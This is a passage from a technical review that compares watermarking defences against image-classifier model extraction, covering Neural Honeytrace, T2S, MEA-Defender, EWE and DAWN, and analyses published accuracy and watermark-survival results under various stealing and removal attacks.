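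Neural Honeytrace adds the mark to the answers of a finished model, without any training. Xu and colleagues build it in five steps.

1. The owner runs spliced triggers through the model and stores their features, meaning the numbers that describe an image inside the network's last layer.
2. For each query, the service averages the squared distance between the query's features and the stored ones. It subtracts this average from a constant $d$ and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. This gives a similarity score $s$.
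3. If the model's top probability is at least 0.95, the service replaces $s$ with $s^2$, which weakens the mark.
4. The service mixes the model's logits, $l$, with the logits of a real image from the watermark's class, $l_{\text{ref}}$:

$$l_{\text{mix}} = (1 - s^{\alpha})\, l + s^{\alpha}\, l_{\text{ref}}.$$

5. With probability $s^{\beta}$, the service discards the mixture and returns $l_{\text{ref}}$ with a little noise. This is a random label flip.

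Xu and colleagues set $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 3$ on all four datasets. The table shows how these settings affect three example queries.

| Similarity from step 2 | Weight of the mark, unsure model | Chance of a flip, unsure model | Weight of the mark, confident model | Chance of a flip, confident model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.8% | 0.16% | 0.006% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
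| 0.9 | 81% | 73% | 66% | 53% |

The flips are meant for thieves who receive only hard labels and so cannot see a small shift in the probabilities. Among many queries with a similarity of 0.5 for which the classifier's prediction is uncertain, at least one in eight will return the watermark's label, and the copy can learn from that frequency.

The constant $d$ determines how far from the triggers the mark extends. It is 0.85 on CIFAR-10, 1.00 on CIFAR-100 and 1.05 on Caltech-256 and CUB-200. A larger $d$ raises the similarity of most affected queries, and smaller values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ strengthen the mark at a given similarity. In the CIFAR-100 tests, such changes produced stronger marks and lower protected accuracy. The owner can therefore decide how much accuracy to give up and tune the settings on a test set.

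### Training against a simulated thief

T2S, from Mei and colleagues, optimises the mark's survival directly. The owner starts with a marked model and an unmarked one, which serves as a simulated stolen copy. In each round, the simulated copy takes one training step towards the marked model's soft labels on ordinary images. The owner then measures the simulated copy's error on the triggers and calculates which change to the marked model would have reduced that error, given how the copy learns from it. If $\theta$ stands for the marked model's weights, the update is

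$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{mark}}}{\partial \theta} + \alpha\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \theta}\right),$$

where $L_{\text{mark}}$ is the simulated copy's loss on the triggers, $L_{\text{task}}$ is the marked model's loss on ordinary images and $\mu$ is the step size. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in Neural Honeytrace. It is the weight on accuracy, so raising it protects accuracy and weakens the mark. Mei and colleagues use 50 for CIFAR-10 and 15 for CIFAR-100.

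They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment without this rehearsal, using three kinds of trigger. The table gives the results for copies stolen with soft labels.

| Trigger | Without rehearsal: accuracy | WSR | With rehearsal: accuracy | WSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated images | 86.04% | 52.33% | 86.10% | 94.47% |
| Two spliced images | 86.69% | 31.30% | 83.31% | 99.73% |
| Ordinary images with a learned pattern | 86.97% | 3.73% | 86.87% | 99.87% |

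With the default learned pattern, the copy's WSR rose by 96 points and its accuracy changed by a tenth of a point, less than the variation between repeated runs. A watermark can therefore become much stronger without making the copy less accurate. With spliced triggers, the copy lost about 3.4 points of accuracy, so the effect on accuracy depends on the trigger as well as the training method.

### What the owner pays

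Reported accuracy losses for the same watermark differ widely, partly because each reflects only one choice of settings. Jia and colleagues report that EWE lowers protected accuracy by 0.81 points on average, but they compare it with models that already carry a simpler watermark, so the figure excludes any accuracy lost to basic watermarking.

On the Fashion-MNIST clothing images, their small EWE network scored 90.31%, only 0.17 points below this baseline, and had a WSR of 87.83%. Yang and colleagues trained a similarly small network with EWE when they tested DeepTracer. It reached a WSR of 100%, but its accuracy was only 86.33%, 5.17 points below an unmarked model. A heavier weight on the mark could explain both the higher WSR and the larger loss of accuracy. DeepTracer lost 0.06 points in the same comparison and also had a WSR of 100% on the protected model.

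The reported results for MEA-Defender differ more. On CIFAR-10, *ComMark* reports an accuracy drop of 0.90 points, while *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop of 17.7 points. A difference this large probably comes from the training set-up, and it makes any single figure for MEA-Defender's accuracy drop nearly meaningless.

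A watermark can greatly reduce accuracy and still not survive distillation. Hu and colleagues found that MEA-Defender lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 15.7 points. When they distilled the marked models using a fifth of the training data, they identified none of the resulting copies, even with a threshold that allowed 5% false positives.

The choice of classes also affects the loss of accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model that Mei and colleagues use in their main T2S tests labels trucks as frogs and lost half a point of accuracy. Across all pairs of classes, accuracy averaged 88.34%, a loss of about 1.7 points. The copies' WSR averaged 99.27% and was lowest, at 78%, when cats were labelled as dogs. An owner who cannot test every pair can expect to lose somewhat more accuracy than the half point in the main tests.

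### How the thief's images change the result

When Xu and colleagues tested Neural Honeytrace, the query images that gave the thief a more accurate copy also gave a lower WSR. They attacked their CIFAR-10 model with two collections of images. Copies made with CIFAR-10 images averaged 83.55% accuracy and 29.18% WSR, while copies made with Tiny-ImageNet images averaged 76.68% accuracy and 58.60% WSR.

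The table compares this result with results for MEA-Defender and T2S. The Neural Honeytrace figures are averages over ten attacks, and the others come from a KnockoffNet attack.

| Watermark and protected model | Queries from the model's own dataset: accuracy | WSR | Queries from Tiny-ImageNet: accuracy | WSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Honeytrace, CIFAR-10 | 83.55% | 29.18% | 76.68% | 58.60% |
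| Neural Honeytrace, CIFAR-100 | 56.15% | 21.44% | 43.21% | 55.62% |
| MEA-Defender, CIFAR-10 | 81.70% | 97.93% | 76.29% | 97.99% |
| T2S, CIFAR-10 | 86.87% | 99.87% | 87.49% | 100.00% |
| T2S, CIFAR-100 | 65.27% | 95.42% | 65.44% | 98.52% |

Only Neural Honeytrace shows a strong trade-off. A likely reason is that step 3 of its design gives cleaner answers to anyone, including a thief, whose images resemble the model's own dataset. MEA-Defender and T2S have no such rule.

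Even with Neural Honeytrace, less accurate copies do not always have a higher WSR. When attackers queried the CIFAR-100 model with CIFAR-10 images, the copies averaged 33.20% accuracy and 30.72% WSR, both lower than with Tiny-ImageNet. CIFAR-10 covers only ten kinds of object, so these queries may have missed much of what the model had learned, including the region near the triggers. The number of queries mattered much less. Increasing it from 5,000 to 50,000 raised the accuracy of the CIFAR-100 copies slightly and left the WSR about the same.

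Mei and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar query images transfer the T2S mark to the stolen copy better, because learning the main task partly suppresses the mark on familiar images. Their results support this only weakly. On the CIFAR-100 model, Tiny-ImageNet queries gave a higher WSR than CIFAR-100 queries, but CIFAR-10 queries gave a slightly lower one (94.48%).

### When the mark also spoils the copy

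On CUB-200, the copy of the Neural Honeytrace model made with plain KnockoffNet was about 31 percentage points less accurate than copies of the other watermarked models, but its watermark success rate was lower than that of the MEA-Defender copy (52.80% versus 69.40%).

A CIFAR-100 experiment with two triggers also suggests that watermark success is partly separate from how much the watermark lowers the copy's accuracy. Xu and colleagues ran Neural Honeytrace with a white square as the trigger and then with spliced images. Over ten attacks, the copies' average accuracy was nearly the same, at 42.46% with the square and 43.21% with spliced images. Averaging the ten published success rates gives 28.5% for the square and nearly twice that, 55.6%, for spliced images.

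A thief who suspects a watermark will want to know how much accuracy the stolen copy would lose if the watermark were removed. The next table gives results for KnockoffNet attacks on the CUB-200 models.

| Attack | MEA-Defender: accuracy | WSR | Neural Honeytrace: accuracy | WSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 74.08% | 69.40% | 42.61% | 52.80% |
| S4L | 69.47% | 15.60% | 42.42% | 53.80% |
| Smoothing | 68.78% | 4.00% | 50.00% | 34.20% |
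| D-DAE | 64.76% | 29.20% | 52.65% | 40.80% |
| p-Bayes | 74.01% | 65.20% | 54.54% | 25.60% |
| Top-1 (hard labels) | 50.91% | 97.60% | 36.49% | 46.40% |

Against MEA-Defender, a thief can use Smoothing to reduce the WSR from 69.40% to 4.00%, and the copy loses about five points of accuracy. Against Neural Honeytrace, p-Bayes halves the WSR and makes the copy about twelve points more accurate, so a thief has a reason to use it even without worrying about a watermark. But that copy is still 14 points less accurate than the Smoothing copy of the MEA-Defender model. Neural Honeytrace therefore offers more protection against a competing service on this dataset, even when its watermark is weakened.

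A watermark can also have a perfect success rate on a copy that is too inaccurate to be useful. In the traffic-sign tests of *ComMark*, a KnockoffNet copy trained on soft labels had a WSR of 100% but an accuracy of 4.69%, compared with 94.06% for the protected model. A network that gave every image the watermark's label would also have a WSR of 100%, but it would be right only on the few test images in that class. The ComMark copy may have done something close to this. MEA-Defender's copy in the same test had a WSR of 98.06% and an accuracy of 89.69%, which is much better evidence that a watermark can survive in a useful model.

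On CIFAR-10, the order reversed. ComMark's copy had an accuracy of 72.32% and a watermark success rate of 98.93%, while MEA-Defender's copy had an accuracy of 35.74% and a success rate of 96.88%. An evaluator could check whether a copy just overuses one label by counting how often it gives that label to ordinary test images.

### Do hard labels leave room for a mark?

Xu and colleagues use information theory to argue that earlier watermarks cannot transfer to a stolen copy when the thief receives only hard labels. They measure information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Their argument has five premises.

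1. The thief's queries contain no triggers, so the answers cannot convey whether a trigger is present. They can convey only how similar each query is to the triggers.
2. Conveying that similarity takes a certain amount of information. For EWE on a CIFAR-10 model, with similarity rounded to steps of 0.01, the estimate is 4.98 bits per query.
3. An answer has limited room. Ten probabilities rounded to steps of 0.01 can carry about 11.74 bits, while a hard label can carry at most $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits.
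4. The class itself can take up 3.32 bits. Soft labels have room for the class and the similarity together, which need 8.30 bits. Hard labels do not have room even for the similarity alone.
5. With more classes, a hard label has more room, but it still names only one class. Each answer can carry either the correct class or the mark.

They conclude that the transmission error approaches 100% and that the mark does not transfer. The numbers do not support such a strong conclusion. The formula they use, from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, is

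$$R = \frac{K}{1 - H(e)}, \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e),$$

where $K$ is the room in each answer and $R$ is the highest rate at which information can pass if a share $e$ of the bits may arrive wrong. With $K = 3.32$ and $R = 4.98$, $H(e)$ is one third and $e$ is about 6%. If the answer has to carry the class as well, $R$ is 8.30 and $e$ is about 15%. These are limits for the best possible encoding, which a trained classifier will not reach, but they are far from 100%.

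Premise 4 also depends on the number of classes. A hard label can carry 4.98 bits if the model has 32 or more classes, and one from a CUB-200 model can carry 7.64 bits. For such models, the argument depends on premise 5.

More seriously, the copy needs to learn only one rough rule, such as "things like this are birds", rather than the exact similarity of every query, and it can learn that rule from thousands of answers. Together, 50,000 hard labels from a ten-class model can carry up to 166,000 bits. Xu and colleagues rely on this when they use random flips to spread the mark over many queries. DAWN also sends its mark entirely through top classes and gives up the correct answer on only a few queries.

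A watermark that mostly makes small changes to the probabilities of classes other than the top one will lose much of its effect when the attacker sees only hard labels, because those labels hide the changes. This claim is narrower, and the objections above do not apply to it.

Hu and colleagues make a related argument about what they call a "capacity crisis". Their argument concerns the labels that the owner reads when testing a suspected model, not the labels on which the thief trains. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the label that a model gives to an image, $Y$ for the image's true class and $Y_w$ for a watermark label chosen independently of the true class. With $c$ classes, they prove that

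$$I(\hat{Y}; Y_w \mid Y) \le \log_2 c - I(\hat{Y}; Y).$$

The left side is the information that the model's label gives about the watermark once the true class is known. The last term is the information that the label gives about the true class. If a ten-class model always gives the true class, and the classes are equally common, the right side is 3.32 − 3.32 = 0, so the label can give no information about the watermark beyond what the true class gives.

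The bound is correct, but it applies when true classes and watermark labels are compared on the same images. An owner wants the watermark's label on the triggers and the true class on everything else. A model that can distinguish triggers from ordinary images can do both without losing accuracy for customers. The conflict lowers accuracy or watermark success when the model cannot distinguish them.

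Their own experiment may be such a case. They used 250 rotated CIFAR-10 images from one class as triggers. When all the triggers had the same wrong label, protected accuracy fell from 93.83% to 82.52%. Misclassifying every image of one class would lower accuracy by at most ten points, so errors must have increased in other classes too. When each trigger had a random label, protected accuracy fell only to 91.55%, but the WSR after distillation was 13.07%, close to guessing, compared with 46.53% for the single wrong label. Random labels make an ownership claim easier to test statistically, but here they hardly transferred to the copy.

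Hu and colleagues propose checking the suspected model's few highest class probabilities instead of only its top class. With this method, they identified all their CIFAR-10 copies and 55% of their CIFAR-100 copies when the thief trained only on hard labels. Those labels must have carried some trace of the watermark, since the thief received nothing else from the protected model.

The results for the five watermarks of Xu and colleagues only partly support the claim that hard labels block a watermark. Each entry below gives the watermark success rate (WSR) of a KnockoffNet copy trained on soft labels, then of one trained on hard labels.

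| Watermark | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWE | 39.90% → 8.90% | 22.00% → 0.00% | 1.60% → 3.20% | 50.40% → 34.80% |
| Composite Backdoor | 43.80% → 26.40% | 27.00% → 9.00% | 1.80% → 2.20% | 67.60% → 67.00% |
| MEA-Defender | 61.80% → 40.80% | 38.00% → 14.00% | 41.60% → 29.20% | 69.40% → 97.60% |
| DAWN | 49.11% → 49.44% | 46.60% → 48.00% | 43.40% → 49.10% | 45.48% → 48.43% |
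| Neural Honeytrace | 65.00% → 47.80% | 52.40% → 76.40% | 59.60% → 38.60% | 52.80% → 46.40% |

EWE, Composite Backdoor and MEA-Defender all weakened on the two CIFAR datasets, which is consistent with the argument. Lv and colleagues also state that MEA-Defender does not survive hard labels, but its 40.80% WSR on CIFAR-10 is above their own 30% threshold for inferring theft. T2S is a more direct counterexample. Its CIFAR-10 copies had a WSR of 97.56% when the thief received only hard labels, even though a ten-class label carries very little information and T2S adds no random flips.

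The most surprising result is MEA-Defender's on CUB-200, where WSR rose from 69.40% with soft labels to 97.60% with hard ones. Xu and colleagues explain that the marked model gives the triggers and many of the thief's images similar features, so it mislabels a large number of queries. If so, the watermark has changed the top class for those queries, and hard labels can transfer it to the copy. Hard labels may even strengthen the watermark, because a soft label that gives 0.4 to the watermark's class and 0.3 to the next class becomes a hard label that gives the watermark's class 1.

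This explanation is consistent with MEA-Defender's protected accuracy of 82.67% on CUB-200, the highest of the five. The thief's queries are general ImageNet pictures, while the test set contains only birds, so the protected model could mislabel many queries and still classify the test images well.

Xu and colleagues also link the mislabelling to the copy's low accuracy of 50.91%. This link is doubtful because the hard-label copies of the DAWN and EWE models scored almost the same, 50.61% and 49.62%, with much lower success rates. Most of the accuracy loss probably comes from the hard labels. The copy might also give the watermark's label to almost any spliced picture of birds, which would produce a high WSR even if it had not learned the mark precisely. Testing these explanations would be easier if we knew how many of the thief's 50,000 queries received the watermark's label and how often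 the copy gives that label to birds spliced in the wrong way.

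## Averages and worst cases over a set of attacks

The success rate of a watermark depends heavily on how the thief made the copy. On the bird dataset CUB-200, Xu and colleagues measured watermark success rates (WSR) from 4.00% to 97.60% on copies of the same MEA-Defender model. They condense results like these into two summary rows, "Avg / Max E-Acc" and "Avg / Min WSR". If attack $i$ produces a copy with accuracy $A_i$ and watermark success rate $W_i$, the rows contain

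$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} A_i, \qquad \max_i A_i, \qquad \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} W_i, \qquad \min_i W_i.$$

The maximum accuracy, which the ModelGuard tables also use, and the minimum WSR are the owner's worst cases.

### Which thief each number describes

An average gives every attack the same weight. Xu and colleagues combined S4L and Smoothing only with KnockoffNet queries, so their averages weight the attacks as if 60% of thieves used KnockoffNet and 40% used JBDA-TR, a fifth trained on hard labels and a tenth used Smoothing. These shares come from the test design, not from data about real thieves. An evaluator can also raise the average by adding attacks that the watermark survives. Xu and colleagues separately made five data-free copies of their CIFAR-10 model, with an average WSR of 61.1%. Including them would raise Neural Honeytrace's average from 58.60% to 59.4% and leave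 its minimum unchanged.

The maximum E-Acc is the accuracy a thief gets by trying all ten attacks and keeping the most accurate copy. This is realistic, because a few hundred labelled images are enough to compare the copies. The average E-Acc is hard to interpret because it includes copies that such a thief would discard. For example, Neural Honeytrace's average of 38.70% on CUB-200 includes a copy with an accuracy of 22.71%.

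Using the minimum WSR means assuming more about the thief, because a thief without the secret triggers cannot measure the WSR or tell which of ten copies has lost the watermark. Jia and colleagues ran an attack on their own watermark, EWE, in which the thief knows everything about the watermark except which class the triggers come from and which class the owner assigns to them. The thief guesses this pair and trains the copy to keep the two groups apart. On handwritten digits, a correct guess reduced the WSR from 41.62% to 0.08%, but a wrong guess reduced it only to 30.14%. A thief guessing at random among the 90 possible pairs has a 1 in 90 chance of reaching the 0.08% minimum, and would not know if they had. The expected WSR for a random guess is about 29.8%.

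A thief can use published evaluations to choose a better attack. On CUB-200, Smoothing gave the lowest WSR, or tied for the lowest, on four of the five watermarks, with rates between 0.00% and 4.00%. Its copies were five to six points less accurate than the most accurate ones. A thief could therefore choose Smoothing without knowing which of these four watermarks the owner used, so the minimum WSR is a realistic worst case for them.

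### A ranking that depends on the summary

MEA-Defender has a higher average WSR on CUB-200 than Neural Honeytrace and a higher protected accuracy (82.67% against 80.13%), but a much lower minimum WSR. The average and minimum in the table below are the values Xu and colleagues published, and the other rows are recalculated from the same ten results.

| Summary of the ten success rates | MEA-Defender | Neural Honeytrace |
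|---|---|---|
| Average | 53.52% | 44.12% |
| Average without the two Top-1 attacks | 43.2% | 43.7% |
| Median | 67.3% | 45.9% |
| Minimum | 4.00% | 25.60% |
| WSR of the most accurate copy | 69.40% | 25.60% |

Four attacks on MEA-Defender left a WSR between 4.00% and 29.20%, and the other six left one between 65.20% and 97.60%, so no copy was close to the average of 53.52%. Neural Honeytrace's WSRs all lie between 25.60% and 56.20%, so its average describes a typical copy fairly well.

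MEA-Defender's rates were 97.60% and 92.20% under the two Top-1 attacks, which train on hard labels. Its nine-point lead in the averages comes entirely from these two attacks. Without them, the order reverses, though the new gap of half a point is too small to support a ranking.

Whether to include those attacks depends on the service. If the owner returns only hard labels, the two Top-1 results are the relevant ones, and MEA-Defender averages 94.9% on them, compared with 45.9% for Neural Honeytrace. If the owner returns probabilities, a thief has little reason to discard them, because the better Top-1 copy of the MEA-Defender model was 23 points less accurate than the plain KnockoffNet copy. An average over all ten attacks mixes the two cases.

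MEA-Defender's advantage with hard labels also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, its two Top-1 copies averaged 8.0%, against 68.1% for Neural Honeytrace.

### Worst accuracy and worst WSR on different copies

For Neural Honeytrace on CIFAR-10, the summary rows give a maximum E-Acc of 85.81% and a minimum WSR of 36.60%, but none of the ten attacks produced a copy with both values. The most accurate copy came from KnockoffNet with p-Bayes and had a WSR of 53.20%. The copy with the lowest WSR came from JBDA-TR with p-Bayes and had an E-Acc of 78.74%, about seven points below the maximum.

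Reporting each copy's accuracy and WSR together avoids this mistake. It also lets the reader discard copies that a thief would never prefer, because another copy is at least as accurate and shows the mark less often. The remaining copies form a Pareto frontier. The table lists this frontier for each watermark on CUB-200, calculated from the published results.

| Watermark | Accuracy and WSR of the copies on the frontier |
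|---|---|
| DAWN | 74.19% and 43.7%; 68.10% and 0.24% |
| EWE | 73.33% and 50.40%; 72.19% and 26.60%; 68.15% and 1.60% |
| Composite Backdoor | 73.89% and 67.60%; 73.58% and 47.20%; 67.73% and 0.00% |
| MEA-Defender | 74.08% and 69.40%; 74.01% and 65.20%; 69.47% and 15.60%; 68.78% and 4.00% |
| Neural Honeytrace | 54.54% and 25.60% |

The lowest WSR available to a thief who needs an accuracy of at least $a$ is

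$$m(a) = \min\{W_i : A_i \ge a\}.$$

For a thief who needs 50% accuracy, $m$ is 4.00% with MEA-Defender and 25.60% with Neural Honeytrace. For a thief who needs 70%, it is 65.20% with MEA-Defender, and no copy of the Neural Honeytrace model is accurate enough. These values make the choice between the two watermarks clearer than the summary rows do. MEA-Defender gives the owner better evidence than Neural Honeytrace if the thief takes the most accurate copy, but very little if the thief accepts about five points less accuracy.

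Lukas and colleagues also draw a Pareto frontier, but theirs compares watermarks. They plot each of eleven watermarks as one point, based on the accuracy lost and the watermark remaining after the best attack on it. The frontier contains the watermarks that no other beats on both measures. On CIFAR-10 these are EWE, Content and DeepMarks, and on ImageNet only EWE. None of the eleven, including those on the frontier, withstood every attack.

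### Counting only accurate copies

A thief can remove any watermark by ruining the copy. Lukas and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the copy's WSR is below the watermark's decision threshold and its accuracy is at most five percentage points below the protected model's.

They use this criterion to define a contest between owner and thief. Write $d$ for the owner's settings and $a$ for the thief's choice of attack and its settings. The payoff $V(d, a)$ is the copy's accuracy if the attack succeeds and zero if it fails. The thief wants a high payoff and the owner a low one, so the value of the contest is

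$$\min_d \max_a V(d, a).$$

This worst case covers both the choice of attack and its settings. It also assumes the owner uses the best available settings, so a watermark does not fail merely because the evaluator tuned it badly. Lukas and colleagues call the solution a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side could improve on alone, but such a pair need not exist. Strictly, the formula gives the owner's best choice when the thief chooses second, which is the right assumption for a worst-case analysis.

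The next table applies the five-point limit to Xu and colleagues' results in two ways. One measures accuracy loss relative to the most accurate copy of the same protected model, and the other measures it relative to the protected model itself, as Lukas and colleagues do. Of the figures in the table, only the minimum over all ten attacks is published.

| Dataset and watermark | Lowest WSR, all ten copies | Copies within 5 points of the best copy | Copies within 5 points of the protected model |
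|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Neural Honeytrace | 36.60% | 47.80% | no such copy |
| CIFAR-100, MEA-Defender | 2.00% | 18.00% | 38.00% |
| CIFAR-100, Neural Honeytrace | 29.60% | 32.60% | no such copy |
| Caltech-256, MEA-Defender | 8.20% | 8.20% | 8.20% |
| Caltech-256, Neural Honeytrace | 20.40% | 22.20% | 22.20% |
| CUB-200, MEA-Defender | 4.00% | 15.60% | no such copy |
| CUB-200, Neural Honeytrace | 25.60% | 25.60% | no such copy |

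With the limit measured from the best copy, Neural Honeytrace still has the higher minimum on all three datasets where the table includes both watermarks. On CUB-200, its lead shrinks from 21.6 points to 10.0, but that lead depends on the exact limit. The Smoothing copy of the MEA-Defender model is 5.3 points less accurate than the best copy, so a limit of 5.5 points would bring MEA-Defender's minimum back to 4.00%. A frontier shows this sensitivity, which can't be seen from a single filtered minimum.

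The average and the minimum also still favor different watermarks after filtering. Among the CUB-200 copies that pass the filter, MEA-Defender has the higher average (50.1% against 33.5%), but Neural Honeytrace has the higher minimum.

Each way of measuring the loss has a weakness. A watermark may pass the criterion of Lukas and colleagues because the model is hard to extract. On CUB-200, both watermarks withstood every attack by this criterion, since no copy of either model came within five points of the protected model's accuracy. But CUB-200 models are hard to extract with general ImageNet pictures. Even the best copy of the undefended model in the ModelGuard tests was 11 points less accurate than the original.

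Measuring from the best copy has the opposite problem. It accepts a Neural Honeytrace copy with 50.00% accuracy and rejects a MEA-Defender copy with 68.78%, although the second is far more useful to a thief. A fairer reference would be the best copy of an unmarked model, which would be the same for every watermark. If that copy were about 74% accurate, as the results for the other watermarks suggest, the minimum for MEA-Defender would be 15.60% and no copy of the Neural Honeytrace model would qualify.

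### What ten attacks leave open

Lv and colleagues conclude that MEA-Defender is robust against different model extraction attacks. According to Xu and colleagues, earlier evaluations of such watermarks used only naive attackers, and the 4.00% that Smoothing left on CUB-200 shows how much those evaluations can miss. Xu and colleagues conclude that Neural Honeytrace's minimum WSR ensures its effectiveness even in the worst case. Their conclusion has the same weakness, because the minimum over ten attacks does not guarantee a result for any other attack.

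If attacks were random draws from one population, an eleventh attack would have a one in eleven chance of giving the lowest WSR so far. Real attackers look for weaknesses, so the risk is probably higher. For example, nine of the ten attacks on CUB-200 left DAWN with a WSR between 42.72% and 48.55%, but Smoothing, which Lukas and colleagues designed specifically against DAWN, left it with 0.24%. None of the ten attacks was designed specifically against Neural Honeytrace.

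The main comparison also leaves out queries from the model's own dataset, which seem the most likely to remove a watermark. Lukas and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, copies trained on images from a different domain kept almost all the watermarks, and that access to images from the model's own domain was crucial for removing them.

When Xu and colleagues let the thief query the protected model with its training set, Neural Honeytrace's minimum WSR fell from 36.60% to 22.20% on CIFAR-10 and from 29.60% to 14.40% on CIFAR-100. One CIFAR-100 copy had a WSR of 16.60% and reached 69.30% accuracy, less than four points below the protected model. No copy in the main comparison came within 16 points. Few thieves would have the owner's training images, so this test probably overstates the danger, but a thief with similar images could get part of the benefit.

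Xu and colleagues also report an oracle attack separately from the ten other attacks. In this attack, the thief trains a network to undo the watermark's changes to the answers. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results.

| Watermark | Plain copy: accuracy | WSR | Oracle copy: accuracy | WSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWE | 88.71% | 39.90% | 86.02% | 4.40% |
| Composite Backdoor | 85.47% | 43.80% | 85.25% | 10.40% |
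| MEA-Defender | 88.15% | 61.80% | 86.10% | 10.80% |
| Neural Honeytrace | 83.23% | 65.00% | 64.19% | 11.80% |

Adding this attack to the ten would lower Neural Honeytrace's minimum on CIFAR-10 from 36.60% to 11.80%. The filtered minimum would stay at 47.80%, because the oracle copy is more than 20 points less accurate than the best one. The MEA-Defender copy lost almost as much of the watermark but only about two points of accuracy. The four oracle success rates are similar, so success rates alone would not show that the attack reduced accuracy much more against Neural Honeytrace.

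Thieves can also combine attacks. Lukas and colleagues tested transfer learning, in which the thief takes a network already trained for another task and continues training it on the protected model's answers. On CIFAR-10, this removed all eleven watermarks. On ImageNet, no single attack removed all eleven, but transfer learning combined with label smoothing, which makes the training labels less confident, did. Testing attacks only separately could therefore show that each watermark survives most of them without revealing a combination that removes every watermark.

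### Chance and the minimum

Xu and colleagues' tables give one number per attack, without repeated runs or error bars. Results can vary a great deal between runs. Jia and colleagues report a standard deviation of 12.3 points for EWE on stolen CIFAR-10 models, and 18.0 points on pictures of clothing with a ResNet.

Chance affects a minimum more than an average, because the minimum is the unluckiest result. For ten independent, normally distributed measurements with the same true value, the expected minimum is about 1.54 standard deviations below that value. If Neural Honeytrace's true WSR on CUB-200 were 44.12% under all ten attacks, and the measurements varied as much as EWE's, the expected minimum would be about 25.2%, close to the published 25.60%.

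The weakness is probably not due to chance alone, though its exact size is uncertain. On both CUB-200 and Caltech-256, p-Bayes gave Neural Honeytrace its lowest WSR among the KnockoffNet attacks and among the JBDA-TR attacks. Repeated runs would settle the matter. For watermarks that require training, the evaluator should also retrain the protected model each time, because a poorly embedded watermark would affect all ten copies extracted from that model.

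The number of triggers adds further uncertainty. On CIFAR-100, every WSR for MEA-Defender is a whole percentage, which suggests a test with 100 triggers. The minimum of 2.00%, on which MEA-Defender's published worst-case query count depends, would then be two matches, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.2% to 7%.

### DAWN and the share of queries

DAWN's average depends on Xu and colleagues' assumption that the thief sends half of all queries. If altered answers sent to other customers count as triggers and the copy never matches them, DAWN's WSR is the thief's share of the queries multiplied by the rate at which the copy matches the altered answers sent to the thief.

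On CUB-200, DAWN's average WSR of 40.86% would then correspond to about 82% on the thief's own queries, which would put DAWN first among the five watermarks, ahead of MEA-Defender's 53.52%. With a share of one half, DAWN is fourth, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that thieves rarely send such a large share of the queries. With a share below about 31%, it would be last, and at 10% its average would be about 8%.

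When Szyller counted only the altered answers the thief had received, copies made with ordinary training often matched close to 100% of them. The counting method barely changes the minimum across attacks. After Smoothing, DAWN's rate of 0.24% would be about 0.5% if measured on the thief's own queries, which is still far too low to be useful.

### Different rates for the same watermark

Published success rates for EWE on stolen CIFAR-10 models range from below 20% to almost 100%. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) reported the highest rate in *Class-feature Watermark*, where they tested existing watermarks before proposing their own. The table compares their result with three others.

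| Source | WSR, protected model | Accuracy, stolen copy | WSR, stolen copy | WSR, independent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 25.74% | 81.78% | 18.74% | already subtracted |
| Luan and colleagues | 26.88% | 53.61% | 21.34% | 0.52% |
| Xu and colleagues | not listed | 88.71% | 39.90% | excluded by the counting rule |
| Xiao and colleagues | 99.88% | 89.15% | 99.65% | 17.53% |

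All four copy rates were measured after extraction, but the experiments differ in several ways:

- Jia and colleagues used a ResNet-18 network and let the thief query with the owner's training images.
- Luan and colleagues used the larger ResNet-50, returned only hard labels and made this copy with Knockoff Nets.
- Xu and colleagues used a VGG16 network, returned probabilities and allowed 50,000 queries from Tiny-ImageNet.
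- Xiao and colleagues used ResNet-18 and an attack called MExMI, with 25,000 queries drawn partly from CIFAR-10.

Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from how well the protected model learned the mark, rather than how well the mark survived extraction, so that should be checked first. In the experiments of Jia and colleagues and of Luan and colleagues, the protected model showed the mark on only about a quarter of the triggers, so the copy was unlikely to do much better. The copy's rate was 73% of the protected model's rate in the first case and 79% in the second. In the experiment of Xiao and colleagues, the protected model had learned the mark almost perfectly and the copy kept nearly all of it.

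Differences in counting explain a smaller part of the gap between the results. Subtracting the rate for independent models brings Luan and colleagues' result to 20.8%, close to Jia and colleagues' 18.74%. It brings Xiao and colleagues' result to 82.1%, which is still far higher.

The choice of attack matters too. The copy that gave the 21.34% figure has an accuracy of only 53.61%, more than 32 points below the protected model, so it would fail the accuracy condition of Lukas and colleagues. Luan and colleagues also made five more accurate copies of the same model, with success rates from 5.50% to 36.05%. The copy with the highest rate showed the watermark more often than the protected model did. This could be due to chance, which is another reason to repeat the runs.

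Xiao and colleagues averaged five runs with different random seeds, and EWE's WSR on the stolen copy never differed from its average by more than 0.35 points. The high WSR was therefore reproducible in their set-up, and the much lower rates elsewhere are unlikely to reflect a limit of EWE itself on this dataset. An evaluator who uses EWE as a baseline should report its WSR on the protected model, because a low minimum over ten attacks could mean that the watermark was already weak before any attack.

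Some disagreement remains even when the mark on the protected model is strong. MEA-Defender had a WSR of 100% on Luan and colleagues' protected CIFAR-10 model and 96.50% on Xiao and colleagues'. The mark appeared on 57.93% of triggers in the first experiment's Knockoff Nets copy and on 99.20% in the second's MExMI copy. The two experiments used different networks, attacks and query images, so it is unclear which difference was responsible.

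## Weaknesses that the three measures do not show

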